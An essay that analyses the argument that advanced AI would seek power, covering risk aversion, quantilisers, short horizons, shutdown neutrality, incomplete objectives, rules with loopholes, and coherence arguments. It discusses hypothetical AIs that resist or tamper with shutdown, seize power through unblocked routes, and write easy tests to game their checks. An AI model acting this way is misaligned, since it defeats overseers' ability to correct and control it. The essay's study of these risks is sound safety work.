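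An AI can also be too averse to risk. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success. With the function above, stealing is worth 0.09 and cooperating is worth 0.50. If we replace the 0.01 with 0.1, stealing rises to 0.63 and cooperating only to 0.51, so the AI steals.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tests language models on choices designed to detect this mistake. In one, the model chooses between an 82 per cent chance of $749 and an option with an 80 per cent chance of much larger sums and a 6 per cent chance of $10.50. An AI with the intended attitude takes the first option, because it cares mainly about the chance of a decent sum. An AI that ignores risk takes the second for its higher average payoff, and one that is too averse to risk also takes the second, because even $10.50 matters a lot to it.

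Forethought reports early experiments in which language models learned risk aversion from small gambles and retained much, but not all, of it when the stakes were astronomically large. This is encouraging, but developers can't safely train a model on a real opportunity to take over, so they will always have to extrapolate to the case that matters most.

The function also has an upper limit but no lower one, so an AI that applied it to something other than money might go to great lengths to avoid very bad outcomes. Forethought warns that if such an AI cared only about human welfare, it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

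### Picking at random from the best

Another approach limits how hard the AI searches for the best plan. Jessica Taylor developed it in *Quantilizers* (2016), and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises the results. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities from the base distribution. Apart from ties at the cut-off, an action in the top fraction is therefore chosen with probability b/q, where b is its base probability, and all other actions have probability zero.

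A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Its expected harm of any kind, including kinds the designers never thought of, is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If q is 1 per cent and a person would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantiliser would cause it at most one time in ten thousand.

MIRI gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Suppose human traders would be equally likely to choose any of a million plans, and the most profitable one crashes the market.

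| How the AI chooses | Its plan beats, on average | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the traders | 50% of plans | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Top 10 per cent | 95% of plans | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top 1 per cent | 99.5% of plans | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.01 per cent | 99.995% of plans | 1 in 100 |
| Always the most profitable | every other plan | certain |

The table makes the trade-off look better than it often is, because a plan that beats 99.5 per cent of the others may still achieve far less than the best one. The cap limits the AI's chance of picking a brilliant plan as well as a disastrous one. If one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, an AI that picks from the top 1 per cent has at most a one in ten million chance of finding the cure on each attempt. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects limits on the amount of optimisation to reduce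 performance significantly, and doesn't expect them to be worth it.

The bound also depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking from a large heap of apples with a single rotten one. A random pick is very likely to be safe even if we can't vouch for any particular apple, but someone has to supply a heap that is mostly good. If ordinary human actions already carry large hidden risks, a bound of 100 times those risks doesn't show that the AI is safe.

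In *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey (2019) divides the value of an action into the part that the designers specified and the part that they left out. Quantilising gives the best guarantee if the part they left out can only make things worse and does little harm on average when people act. If that part can be enormously good or enormously bad, copying people is the only method that gives any guarantee. Carey thinks this second case fits a fully general, autonomous task, whose effects may spread a long way.

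He also explains why the choice must be random. An agent that subtracts a penalty for unusual actions and then maximises what is left still tends to settle on one action, and that action may carry a hidden, unlimited loss.

The bound can fail when the AI makes a series of choices. Suppose a disaster requires ten choices, each of which a person would make one time in ten. A person would make all ten once in ten billion times. An AI that picks from the top 10 per cent at every step will make all ten for certain if each of them happens to rank highest. To keep the chance of disaster down to one in a billion, it would have to pick a whole ten-step plan at once, which would require a good model of the long plans that people make.

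Armstrong's objection is weaker against quantilisers. Handing the job to a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but a quantiliser will seldom do it if people seldom would. This protection weakens as people get used to delegating work to powerful AI. If one person in a thousand would hand over the task, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1 per cent of actions may do so up to a tenth of the time.

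In a comment on its risk-aversion proposal, Forethought called how to train a quantiliser an open problem. But language models already use a similar method called "best-of-N" sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a second model, trained to predict quality, selects the one it scores highest. Only an answer the model writes can be selected, so best-of-100 makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as it would be if the model wrote just one. As N grows, though, the selected answer is more likely to exploit flaws in the scoring.

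*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) adds a penalty for answers that the original model would be unlikely to give. The ideal policy under this penalty keeps the part of the model's distribution above a score threshold and drops the rest, as a quantiliser does. Sriraman and Block prove that its performance doesn't decay as N grows, provided the scoring model usually ranks pairs of typical answers correctly. This is good evidence that the idea can work for single answers, but an agent acting in the world makes long series of choices, where the bound is weakest.

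### An AI that cares only about the next hour

Power usually takes time to become useful, so an AI that ignores the distant future has less reason to seek it. Suppose a bid for power reduces an AI's reward by 5 units now and adds 0.1 at every later step. With a discount factor of γ, the later gains are worth 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ) today, which is 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 9.9 at γ = 0.99. The gains outweigh the loss only when γ is above about 0.98. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) likewise finds that an AI has an incentive to confront people only if it values the future highly enough. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's ability to override an AI hinders almost any goal, but it exempts goals that take no time to achieve and agents that don't plan far enough ahead to be affected.

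A short horizon also reduces how much power an AI needs. Thorstad points out that an AI's efforts to avoid shutdown would lead to catastrophe if it thought it had to disempower humanity to succeed. But an AI that cares only about the next hour needs to delay shutdown for just an hour, and locking a door may be enough.

But an AI with a short horizon also has less to lose. Suppose the coffee robot cares only about the cup it is fetching, and its owner won't discover the disabled switch until after delivery. The threat of being scrapped doesn't deter it, so L is zero and it gains by tampering. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) finds a related effect in agents that must avoid running out of resources. They can become risk-seeking with a short horizon, and they become risk-neutral or risk-averse with a longer one. A short horizon therefore protects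 better against slow accumulation of power than against a reckless act with an immediate benefit.

Long tasks require an AI to look further ahead. If each step takes a minute, an AI with γ = 0.99 looks roughly 100 minutes ahead. To care about the result of a month's continuous work, it would need a γ of about 0.99998, and the extra 0.1 per step would then be worth more than 4,000, compared with the 5 it gives up. Developers who train an AI directly on the results of long projects therefore restore much of the incentive that a short horizon removed.

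Developers may be able to train an AI only on near-term results and rely on people for foresight. The Google DeepMind paper describes work by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, who combine this training with an overseer's approval of each step. A coding agent that writes its own tests could otherwise learn to write easy ones, because easy tests make its later code look successful. Under this training, the later success doesn't reinforce the choice of tests, so the agent has to write tests that the overseer thinks are good. Farquhar and colleagues found that this can prevent cheating that takes several steps. The method depends on the overseer recognising a good step before seeing where it leads. If she approves steps merely because similar ones have led to good results, her approval can bring back the long-term incentive.

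Another approach leaves the AI able to plan ahead but makes it indifferent to how long it runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds, simple grid-based games that an agent could make last longer by pressing a button. They scored the agents on neutrality, meaning how evenly an agent spread its choices over the possible lengths, and on how well it did at each length compared with the best possible play. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 for neutrality and a 90/10 split scores about 0.47. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures, so at least in these small worlds, an agent can be useful without trying to prolong its own operation. This training removes a reason to resist shutdown but leaves other reasons to seek power, because money, information and access can still help an agent do its best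 in whatever time it has.

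## What if the AI has other goals, or rules it will not break?

Most people who want more money don't rob banks, because they care about other things too, and an AI might refrain from seeking power for the same reason. Thorstad thinks defenders of the argument must show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in exchange for power. Defenders can answer that other values would stop an AI only if they outweighed what it could gain from power, and that a very capable AI could gain far more from power than a robber could from a bank.

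### How much the other goals have to weigh

Suppose an AI produces one unit of something and values people staying in control at 1,000. Seizing power would end human control and raise its output to a million units. If the AI values each unit at 1, it gains 999,999 and loses 1,000, so it seizes power. If it instead values the natural logarithm of its output, so that every doubling is worth the same amount, it would gain only ln 1,000,000, or about 14, so it leaves people in control.

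| How the AI values output | Gain from power | If human control is worth 10 | If it is worth 1,000 | If it is worth 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit is worth 1 | 999,999 | Seizes power | Seizes power | Leaves people in control |
| Logarithm of output | about 14 | Seizes power | Leaves people in control | Leaves people in control |

Humans lose control only if the AI's bid for power succeeds, so in the cost-benefit condition that loss is subtracted from G, the gain from success. If human control is worth 1,000, G is 998,999 for the first agent and about −986 for the second. The second agent therefore has no reason to seek power, however likely it is to succeed. Seeking power would be worthwhile for it only if success multiplied its output by more than e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits.

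The two agents could be hard to tell apart in advance. At one unit of output, they put the same value on a very small increase. If power would multiply output by only 500, the first agent would gain 499 by seizing it, which is too little, so it would leave people in control, as the second would. Once the multiplier passed about 1,000, the first agent would seize power, because the gain would outweigh its real and unchanged concern for human control.

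Thorstad names two ways a competing value can fail. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent treats some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. The agent that values the logarithm of output and gives human control a value of 10 has this flaw, and a larger weight on human control would fix it. In rapid swamping, an agent values something else so strongly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the disvalue of disempowering people. This happens to the agent that values every unit of output equally and gives human control a value of 1,000. A larger weight on human control helps only until power can bring that agent still more output, so changing how it values output is safer.

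Thorstad doubts that training errors will be large enough to cause either flaw. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that they will be in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Carlsmith examines their argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have a huge mix of preferences, at least one of which is probably open-ended, so that a little more matter and energy would always satisfy it slightly better. One open-ended preference makes the whole mix impossible to satisfy fully.

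Carlsmith replies that an AI might not have so many different preferences, and that even if one of them favours a takeover, the others may outweigh it. The table supports his second reply. The agent that values the logarithm of output has an open-ended preference, because it always wants more, but it leaves people in control if it gives their control enough weight. Yudkowsky and Soares would be right, though, about an agent that values every unit equally. If it had 99 other goals and lost 1,000 on each through a takeover, it would lose 99,000 and still gain 999,999 from the extra output. Their argument therefore works only if the value of some preference keeps growing fast enough with resources to outweigh the others, which is a stronger claim than that the AI will always want a little more.

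### Objectives that leave something out

An AI may also give no weight to something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about this case in a simple model. People care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level.

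The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute left out of its objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. This holds however small the gain, as long as the robot always values more of each attribute in its objective. An agent that values the logarithm of output will therefore preserve human control only if it also values human control. If it gives human control no weight, a gain of 14 is more than enough for it to sacrifice that control.

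Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. People value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Their utility is the sum of the four, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers reward only revenue and quality.

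Suppose revenue and quality start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at about 6.4 each, and none can fall below zero. The total is then about 18.8. As the system shifts resources equally towards revenue and quality, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The designers would see an early improvement and might take it as evidence that they chose the right objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in their own version of the example.

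A total of 14.1 is disappointing but not disastrous. The main theorem shows when outcomes can be far worse. For any level of utility, however low, a robot that fully optimises its incomplete objective will push people's utility to that level or below if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds for every incomplete objective exactly when the set of possible states that people would find tolerable is closed and bounded, wherever we set the bar for "tolerable". Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. The condition holds, for instance, if each attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses and some technical conditions are met. It fails if people would happily swap one attribute for another at a fixed rate and resources allow swaps at the same rate, because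 the robot could then drain one attribute completely and leave people no worse off.

The theorem is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make an AI safe by giving it more goals, because an objective that covers 99 of the 100 things people value still meets the theorem's conditions. But the theorem doesn't cover objectives that include everything people value and get the weights wrong. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources among several attributes and maximises a weighted sum of their logarithms. An attribute with 1 per cent of the total weight gets one unit, which may be far too little but is more than none.

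The result also assumes that the robot already has power. In the model, people can't change the world on their own, and the robot can move it to any possible state. The result therefore describes what a powerful optimiser would do with an incomplete objective, but doesn't show that an AI with such an objective would try to become powerful.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the robot leave unchanged every attribute omitted from its objective. Any gain by that objective is then a real gain for people, but it is hard to stop a robot from affecting many things that nobody has listed. The other is to let people change the objective as the robot works. If the robot may waste resources, switching it off at once gives the best guarantee, because it could otherwise destroy something valuable for a tiny gain. If it doesn't waste resources, people can always direct it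 towards the attributes where more resources would help them most. In the example, they would reward revenue and quality until all four attributes reached 5, and then stop.

Correcting an AI's objective works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with their ability to change its objective. Leaving that ability out of the objective is therefore especially dangerous.

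### Rules about actions

Instead of giving human control a weight, designers could forbid the AI to seize power. Carlsmith explains how such a rule differs from a goal. An agent with a rule against lying rejects any action that involves lying. It isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number it tells over its lifetime, so it refuses to lie now even if it will predictably tell five lies later as a result. An agent with the goal of minimising lies would have a reason to gain power over anyone who might tell one. Turning a rule into a goal can therefore bring back the incentive the rule was meant to block.

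Carlsmith suggests that an AI should treat following instructions in this way too. It should do what its instructions require now, even if that means shutting down and following fewer instructions overall. Such an AI could still work towards distant outcomes when someone told it to. He compares it to a virtuous person who works hard to save children because that is what virtue involves. Likewise, an AI told to pursue profit would do so because that is what following its instructions involves. It would have no separate goal of making a profit that could remain after the instructions ended.

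Tarsney grants that preferences about an agent's own actions limit his theorems. An agent might dislike seeking power so much that it would refrain even when power would help with everything else it wanted, so we could never be certain that an agent with unknown goals would seek power. But if we know nothing about the agent, he argues, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it. The agent might still be more likely than not to choose power.

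For example, suppose power is worth 0.2 to an agent as a means, and its preference about the act itself adds a random amount between −1 and 1, all equally likely. The total is positive 60 per cent of the time. If developers make the preference always an aversion, between −1 and 0, the total is positive only 20 per cent of the time. Tarsney's reply is right about agents whose preferences nobody has influenced, but developers try to instil this aversion, so the prediction depends on how well they succeed.

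Carlsmith thinks making the rule absolute is a bad idea. An AI that gives infinite weight to not lying would care about even a one in a billion chance that a sentence counts as a lie, and it might never say anything useful. An AI with two absolute rules could also face a situation where every option breaks one of them, unless doing nothing is always allowed. He concludes that rules should have a finite weight, large enough to outweigh the incentive to seek power but small enough to let the AI work.

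However, a large enough gain can outweigh a rule that has finite weight. If an AI values every unit of output equally and treats breaking the rule as a loss of 1,000 units, it will still break the rule to gain 999,999. A weighted rule is much more reliable when the AI's other goals have limited value to it, or when it has so few opportunities to gain power that breaking the rule would add little.

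### The nearest plan the rules allow

Even a rule with enough weight blocks only the plans that the AI recognises as breaking it. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe an AI that has learned two goals, to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, and it can invent a wide range of ways to make money, some of them will probably be honest by its standards but not by ours. They call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, a name taken from Yudkowsky.

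A small gap in the AI's rules is dangerous when the AI searches thoroughly for the best plan. Suppose it considers a million plans, 10,000 of which are dishonest, and every dishonest plan makes more money than any honest one. Its idea of honesty is slightly wrong, so it rules out 99.9 per cent of the dishonest plans but permits the other ten. If it picked at random among the permitted plans, it would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing a dishonest one, but if it picks the most profitable, it is certain to choose one of the ten.

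How bad those ten plans are depends on where the AI's idea of honesty is wrong. If it errs only in borderline cases, the AI may choose a misleading advertisement, but if its errors are scattered at random, the AI may choose an enormous fraud. Ngo and colleagues warn that exploiting small loopholes may lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes, citing the theorem on incomplete objectives. That theorem covers only things an objective ignores completely, and a rule that excludes almost every dishonest plan doesn't ignore honesty. The theorem therefore supports their warning only where a loophole lets the AI sacrifice something that no other part of its motivation protects.

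The same reasoning applies to seizing power. Suppose an AI's rules have a 90 per cent chance of blocking each route to a takeover, independently of the others. The chance that they block every route is about 73 per cent if there are three routes, but about 0.5 per cent if there are fifty. Carlsmith accepts that the problem is worst when an AI has very many routes. He adds that the usual argument would then apply even to an AI with perfect human virtues, as long as it cared somewhat about long-term outcomes, because it could look for a perfectly virtuous way to take over.

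This gives developers a reason to block routes in other ways too, such as restricting what the AI can access, and to prefer general rules to long lists. A list that forbids the AI to lie, copy itself or resist shutdown allows every other route, while a rule against taking control from people covers them all. With a general rule, the fifty chances of failure are no longer independent. If the AI understands and accepts the rule, it probably rejects most of the routes, but if it has the rule wrong, it may be willing to take many of them.

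Rules can also fail as an AI learns more. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that defines lying using one picture of the world and then adopts a very different one, so its old definition no longer picks out the same acts. If developers rely on the AI's uncertainty about what people want, it may try to remove that uncertainty in ways people would hate, such as scanning someone's brain. And an AI that refuses to lie could build another AI that lies on its behalf. Carlsmith thinks this last problem may be no harder than the others, since a good enough rule would also forbid building such an AI.

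### Are small flaws fatal?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect modern training to produce a tangle of strange drives that lead to good behaviour in training but very different behaviour elsewhere. They conclude that a superintelligence with such drives would take over and create a world worthless to people. Carlsmith finds a more general assumption behind this, that an AI's motivations must be "exactly right". He accepts it for the sake of argument in one case, granting that slightly wrong values lead to a nearly worthless world if an AI cares about the long-term future and optimises it extremely hard.

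But he doesn't think developers should try to build an AI that people could safely leave in charge of the future. Even one with perfect values would have a reason to take control, because it could then do more good. He wants AI systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, and he argues that they can do this even if their motivations are somewhat flawed or alien.

Carlsmith compares two tasks: recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs and creating the most cat-like image possible. A slightly wrong concept of a cat may be good enough for recognising most cats, but a search for the highest-scoring image will tend to find the concept's errors. He thinks rejecting forbidden actions is more like recognising cats. A person who is honest in the ordinary sense makes sure that an action is honest enough and then chooses on other grounds, without searching for the most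 honest action possible.

He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. This AI might still be safe, because schmonesty could match honesty in every dangerous situation the AI actually meets. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, would also disagree about some far-fetched cases, and we don't take that as a sign that Bob will betray us.

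The comparison with recognising cats is persuasive for an AI that has no strong reason to look for the difference between honesty and schmonesty. It is much weaker for the AI that makes as much money as it can, because its search for profit will find that difference if exploiting it is profitable. Carlsmith acknowledges this in a footnote. Flaws in a rule are dangerous when the rule restrains a separate drive towards some outcome, because the drive remains at full strength. But if the AI pursues the outcome only because it is following instructions, a flaw in how it follows them may also weaken the pursuit. An AI that stops working properly is less useful, but much easier to deal with than one that seizes power.

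A commenter on the essay doubts that ordinary training will produce the safer arrangement. The commenter expects developers to reward AI systems mainly for completing tasks, so that the systems plan for outcomes and the rules only constrain that planning from outside. Such an AI might treat an operator who tells it to stop as an obstacle to finishing the task. The worry is plausible for systems trained heavily on results. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to find out whether a real AI's planning serves its instructions or only works around them.

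Relying on flawed motivations that happen to work also poses a practical difficulty. Developers can safely train and test an AI only where it has no real chance of seizing power, but its rules have to hold where it does. Carlsmith lists several things that could go wrong in the move from the first setting to the second. One is that better opportunities to seize power bring stronger incentives to do so, as with the agent that seizes power only when the multiplier is large enough. He thinks developers might narrow the gap between the settings by checking a random sample of an AI's real work, so that it can't tell which cases people are watching.

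None of this reassures him enough to recommend it as a long-term plan. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems to reject power when their drives are strange, and he wants to use earlier, less capable systems to find a better method. His essay shows that the step from "not exactly right" to "catastrophic" needs a separate argument, but not how often flawed rules would hold.

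### Understanding a limit and caring about it

Language models give sceptics a further reason to think that AI systems will respect the limits people intend. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss programs that repeatedly query a language model to decide how to act. These programs, which they call language agents, store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences.

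"Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" contrasts language agents with an older robot that researchers trained to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. The researchers rewarded the robot for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the brick upside down. A language agent would be told to put the red bricks on the blue ones, and its language model would know that flipping a brick doesn't count. Developers could add side constraints in the same way, such as "Do not harm humans". Because the agent's plans are written in plain language, people or simpler AI systems could read them and stop a dangerous one.

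Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate how much this matters using Carlsmith's 2021 argument. Assuming that AI reaches general human ability, Carlsmith gave a 40 per cent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones. He then gave a 65 per cent chance that some systems would seek power, 40 per cent that this would grow until humanity was disempowered, and 95 per cent that this would be a catastrophe, each assuming the steps before it. The product is about 10 per cent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cut the first and third figures to a tenth of their value and halve the second, which gives about 0.05 per cent. If they instead halve the first and third and cut the second to three-quarters, they get about 1.9 per cent. These calculations show how quickly several reductions multiply, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose the size of each reduction by judgement rather than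 measurement.

They also consider whether the underlying language model might have goals of its own and insert them into the agent's plans. They think this unlikely, because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and people could read any long-term scheme it stored in the agent's memory. This reply is less convincing now. Ngo and colleagues report that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 per cent of a set of difficult questions about matters such as its own architecture and training. Developers now also train language models directly to act as agents and reward them for results, which brings back some of the problems that plain instructions were supposed to avoid.

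Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge another limit. They imagine a language agent mining the seabed, out of contact with its owners, when it discovers an intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They admit that it might carry on mining, though they think a person might do the same. The agent would understand its instructions, but nobody had thought to tell it what to do about intelligent life, so to stop mining it would need to care about more than those instructions.

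Thorstad relies on their argument when he says that language models are much less likely than older systems to exploit a badly worded goal. Ngo and colleagues object that training selects whatever motivations lead to high reward, and these may differ from what the developers wanted even if the AI knows exactly what they wanted. If human raters sometimes reward a false answer because they believe it, an AI can get more reward by being convincing than by being truthful, and understanding people better would help it convince them.

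InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following language model, shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. Ngo and colleagues note that it was trained on instructions in English but also followed them in French, so it had apparently learned something general about doing as people ask. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that it also explained how to steal without getting caught, although its developers wanted it to help only with harmless requests. Its tendency to follow instructions carried over to new situations better than the limits on that tendency did.

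Carlsmith takes a position between the two sides. He agrees that an AI can know what honesty is without being moved by it. But language models learn human concepts such as honesty and harmlessness before developers train them to behave well, so the later training can build on these concepts. Evolution couldn't build on a concept of genetic fitness in the same way, because early humans didn't have one. This difference makes it more likely that training will give AI systems motivations that people recognise, though it doesn't settle how strong those motivations will be. An AI may understand exactly what people mean by staying in control and still value it at 10 instead of 1,000.

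## How much rationality does the argument still need?

An AI that values human control at 10 and gives it up for a gain of 14 has the wrong values, but it still adds up what each plan is worth and picks the plan with the largest total. Adding more goals to the sum, or allowing mistakes in it, still leaves the assumption that the AI maximises expected utility, which satisficers and quantilisers don't do. Developers don't program today's AI systems to do this sum, so defenders need either a reason to expect advanced AI to behave as if it did the sum, or an argument that works without that assumption.

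### Paying to go round in circles

The usual reason for assuming that an AI will be rational is a coherence argument, which aims to show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can make choices that guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea, tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee, and will pay 10p to swap any drink for one it prefers. It starts with coffee and £5. A trader offers it cocoa for the coffee, then tea for the cocoa, then coffee for the tea, at 10p each time. The agent accepts every trade and ends up with the coffee it started with and £4.70. After fifty trades it has no money and a cup of tea, which it likes less than coffee.

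Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses a version in which the agent makes two free swaps, then pays for a third that takes it back to where it began.

A trader can also exploit some attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a certain £30 to an 80 per cent chance of £45, yet prefer a 20 per cent chance of £45 to a 25 per cent chance of £30, even though the second choice is just the first with both probabilities divided by four. Suppose an agent with these preferences has a ticket with a 25 per cent chance of surviving a draw, after which it pays £30. Before the draw, the agent will pay a penny to change the prize to an 80 per cent chance of £45. If the ticket survives, the agent will pay another penny to change the prize back. It therefore ends up one or two pennies worse off than if it had kept the original ticket, whatever the result of the draw.

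These cases correspond to conditions in a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent's preferences fit expected utility maximisation if and only if they meet all four conditions:

- Completeness. Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
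- Independence. If it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both come with the same chance of getting something else instead.
- Continuity. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Omohundro argued that an agent free of such vulnerabilities must act as if it maximises expected utility, and he expected advanced AI to remove them because they waste resources. Yudkowsky developed the argument in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He argues that expected utility matters to an AI regardless of its popularity with academics, because many different theorems point to it and an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit it must be throwing away something it wants. The argument applies even if the AI never calculates utilities, as long as its choices look as if it did.

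### Preferences with gaps

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems that writers on AI safety cite and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. "Dutch book" arguments are, but they concern only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem connects avoiding losses with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Predicting that an AI will maximise expected utility therefore also requires a money-pump argument for each condition, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness fails.

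Completeness is a substantive assumption, even though an agent with two options has to do something. It allows an agent to lack a preference only by being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

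In this money pump, the agent starts with the egg and may swap it for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg. It may then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it doesn't prefer the album either. That leaves it with something worse than it started with. But its preferences didn't require it to make both swaps, whereas the coffee drinker wanted every trade.

Thornley proposes that the agent never take an option worse than one it has already turned down, so once it has given up the egg, it keeps the album. This policy never makes the agent act against a preference if the agent knows in advance which trades are coming and can work out what it would do later. In this example, the policy would conflict with a preference only if the agent preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album. But then the agent would also prefer the egg itself to the album, and it wouldn't have made the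 first swap.

Gaps in an AI's preferences might make it safer. If the coffee robot is indifferent between carrying on and being switched off, slightly better coffee would make it prefer carrying on. If it has a gap between the two, it still has no preference when the coffee is slightly better. But a small loss doesn't create a preference either, so the robot might accept a small loss to stay on. Designers would also have to give it a rule for choosing when it has no preference.

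Critics have objected to both the title and the argument of *There are no coherence theorems*. One reader thinks its definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow, since Yudkowsky claimed only that avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour implies some kind of coherence. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proved a small theorem in the comments. It shows that if an agent can name what it would pay to move between any two worlds, and no series of trades can drain its money, then its preferences contain no cycle like the coffee drinker's. Thornley accepts the theorem but points out that it rules out only cycles, because an agent that can put a price on every move is already assumed to have no gaps in its preferences. Shah had earlier criticised that assumption himself, in different words. Shah and Thornley agree on what the mathematics establishes, and both accept that the case for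 AI risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will have goals.

A more substantial reply is that an agent with gaps in its preferences would lose out in practice. *Why not subagents* argues that any agent that avoids such losses maximises a utility function. Thornley answers that this argument covers only agents that refuse any swap that looks worse by one of their standards. Such an agent would keep its egg even if it could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. An agent that looks two swaps ahead would get the dollar.

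Others suspect that Thornley's policy effectively gives the agent complete preferences. A commenter on *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* says that once the agent commits to a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The author replies that the agent could equally have committed to a different plan, and that repeated choices needn't narrow its options if it knows what choices it might face. The reply seems right about prediction. An observer can find a utility function that fits what the agent did with the egg and the album, but couldn't have used that function beforehand to predict which one it would keep.

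Real systems may not have gaps in their preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values, because raters generally have to pick one of two answers and can't say that the two aren't comparable. Training on this data gives a system no examples of a gap. Thornley has shown that a competent agent could have incomplete preferences, but developers who want such an agent will probably have to build it deliberately.

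### Is it worth being impossible to exploit?

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that advanced AI would bother to protect itself from every money pump. Company boards in fiercely competitive markets decide by majority vote, even though majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, Alice and Bob may prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Boards presumably keep voting because hardly anyone exploits these cycles, or because voting has other advantages.

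A money pump works only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Someone like that could also lie to the agent or threaten it, and perfectly consistent preferences would not protect it from either. Consistency also takes a lot of computation. An agent that tracks fifty yes-or-no facts about the world faces more than a quadrillion combinations, and its preferences would have to be consistent across all of them. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, counts this demand for unlimited computation as a serious drawback of the classical picture. Developers may get more from an AI by improving its understanding of finance than by removing a cycle in its preferences that no trader will find.

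There isn't a money pump for every condition either. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson offers what he considers compelling pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. An AI with an absolute rule against lying violates continuity, because it would pay a penny to avoid even a tiny chance of lying. It gets something it wants each time it pays, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss. Coherence arguments therefore give no reason to expect a capable AI to abandon an absolute rule.

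Adam Bales's last objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. It is the most damaging because it applies even if the rest of the argument succeeds. The coffee drinker who paid 30p to go in a circle, for example, might value cocoa at nine o'clock, tea at five past and coffee at ten past. An AI that only twitches maximises a utility function that values twitching. *Against Instrumental Convergence*, an online essay, similarly argues that such a utility function is just the agent's whole decision procedure written in another form, and that nothing simple follows from its existence. To predict that an AI will seek power, defenders need the further premise that its utility function is about lasting outcomes in the world, which no money pump establishes.

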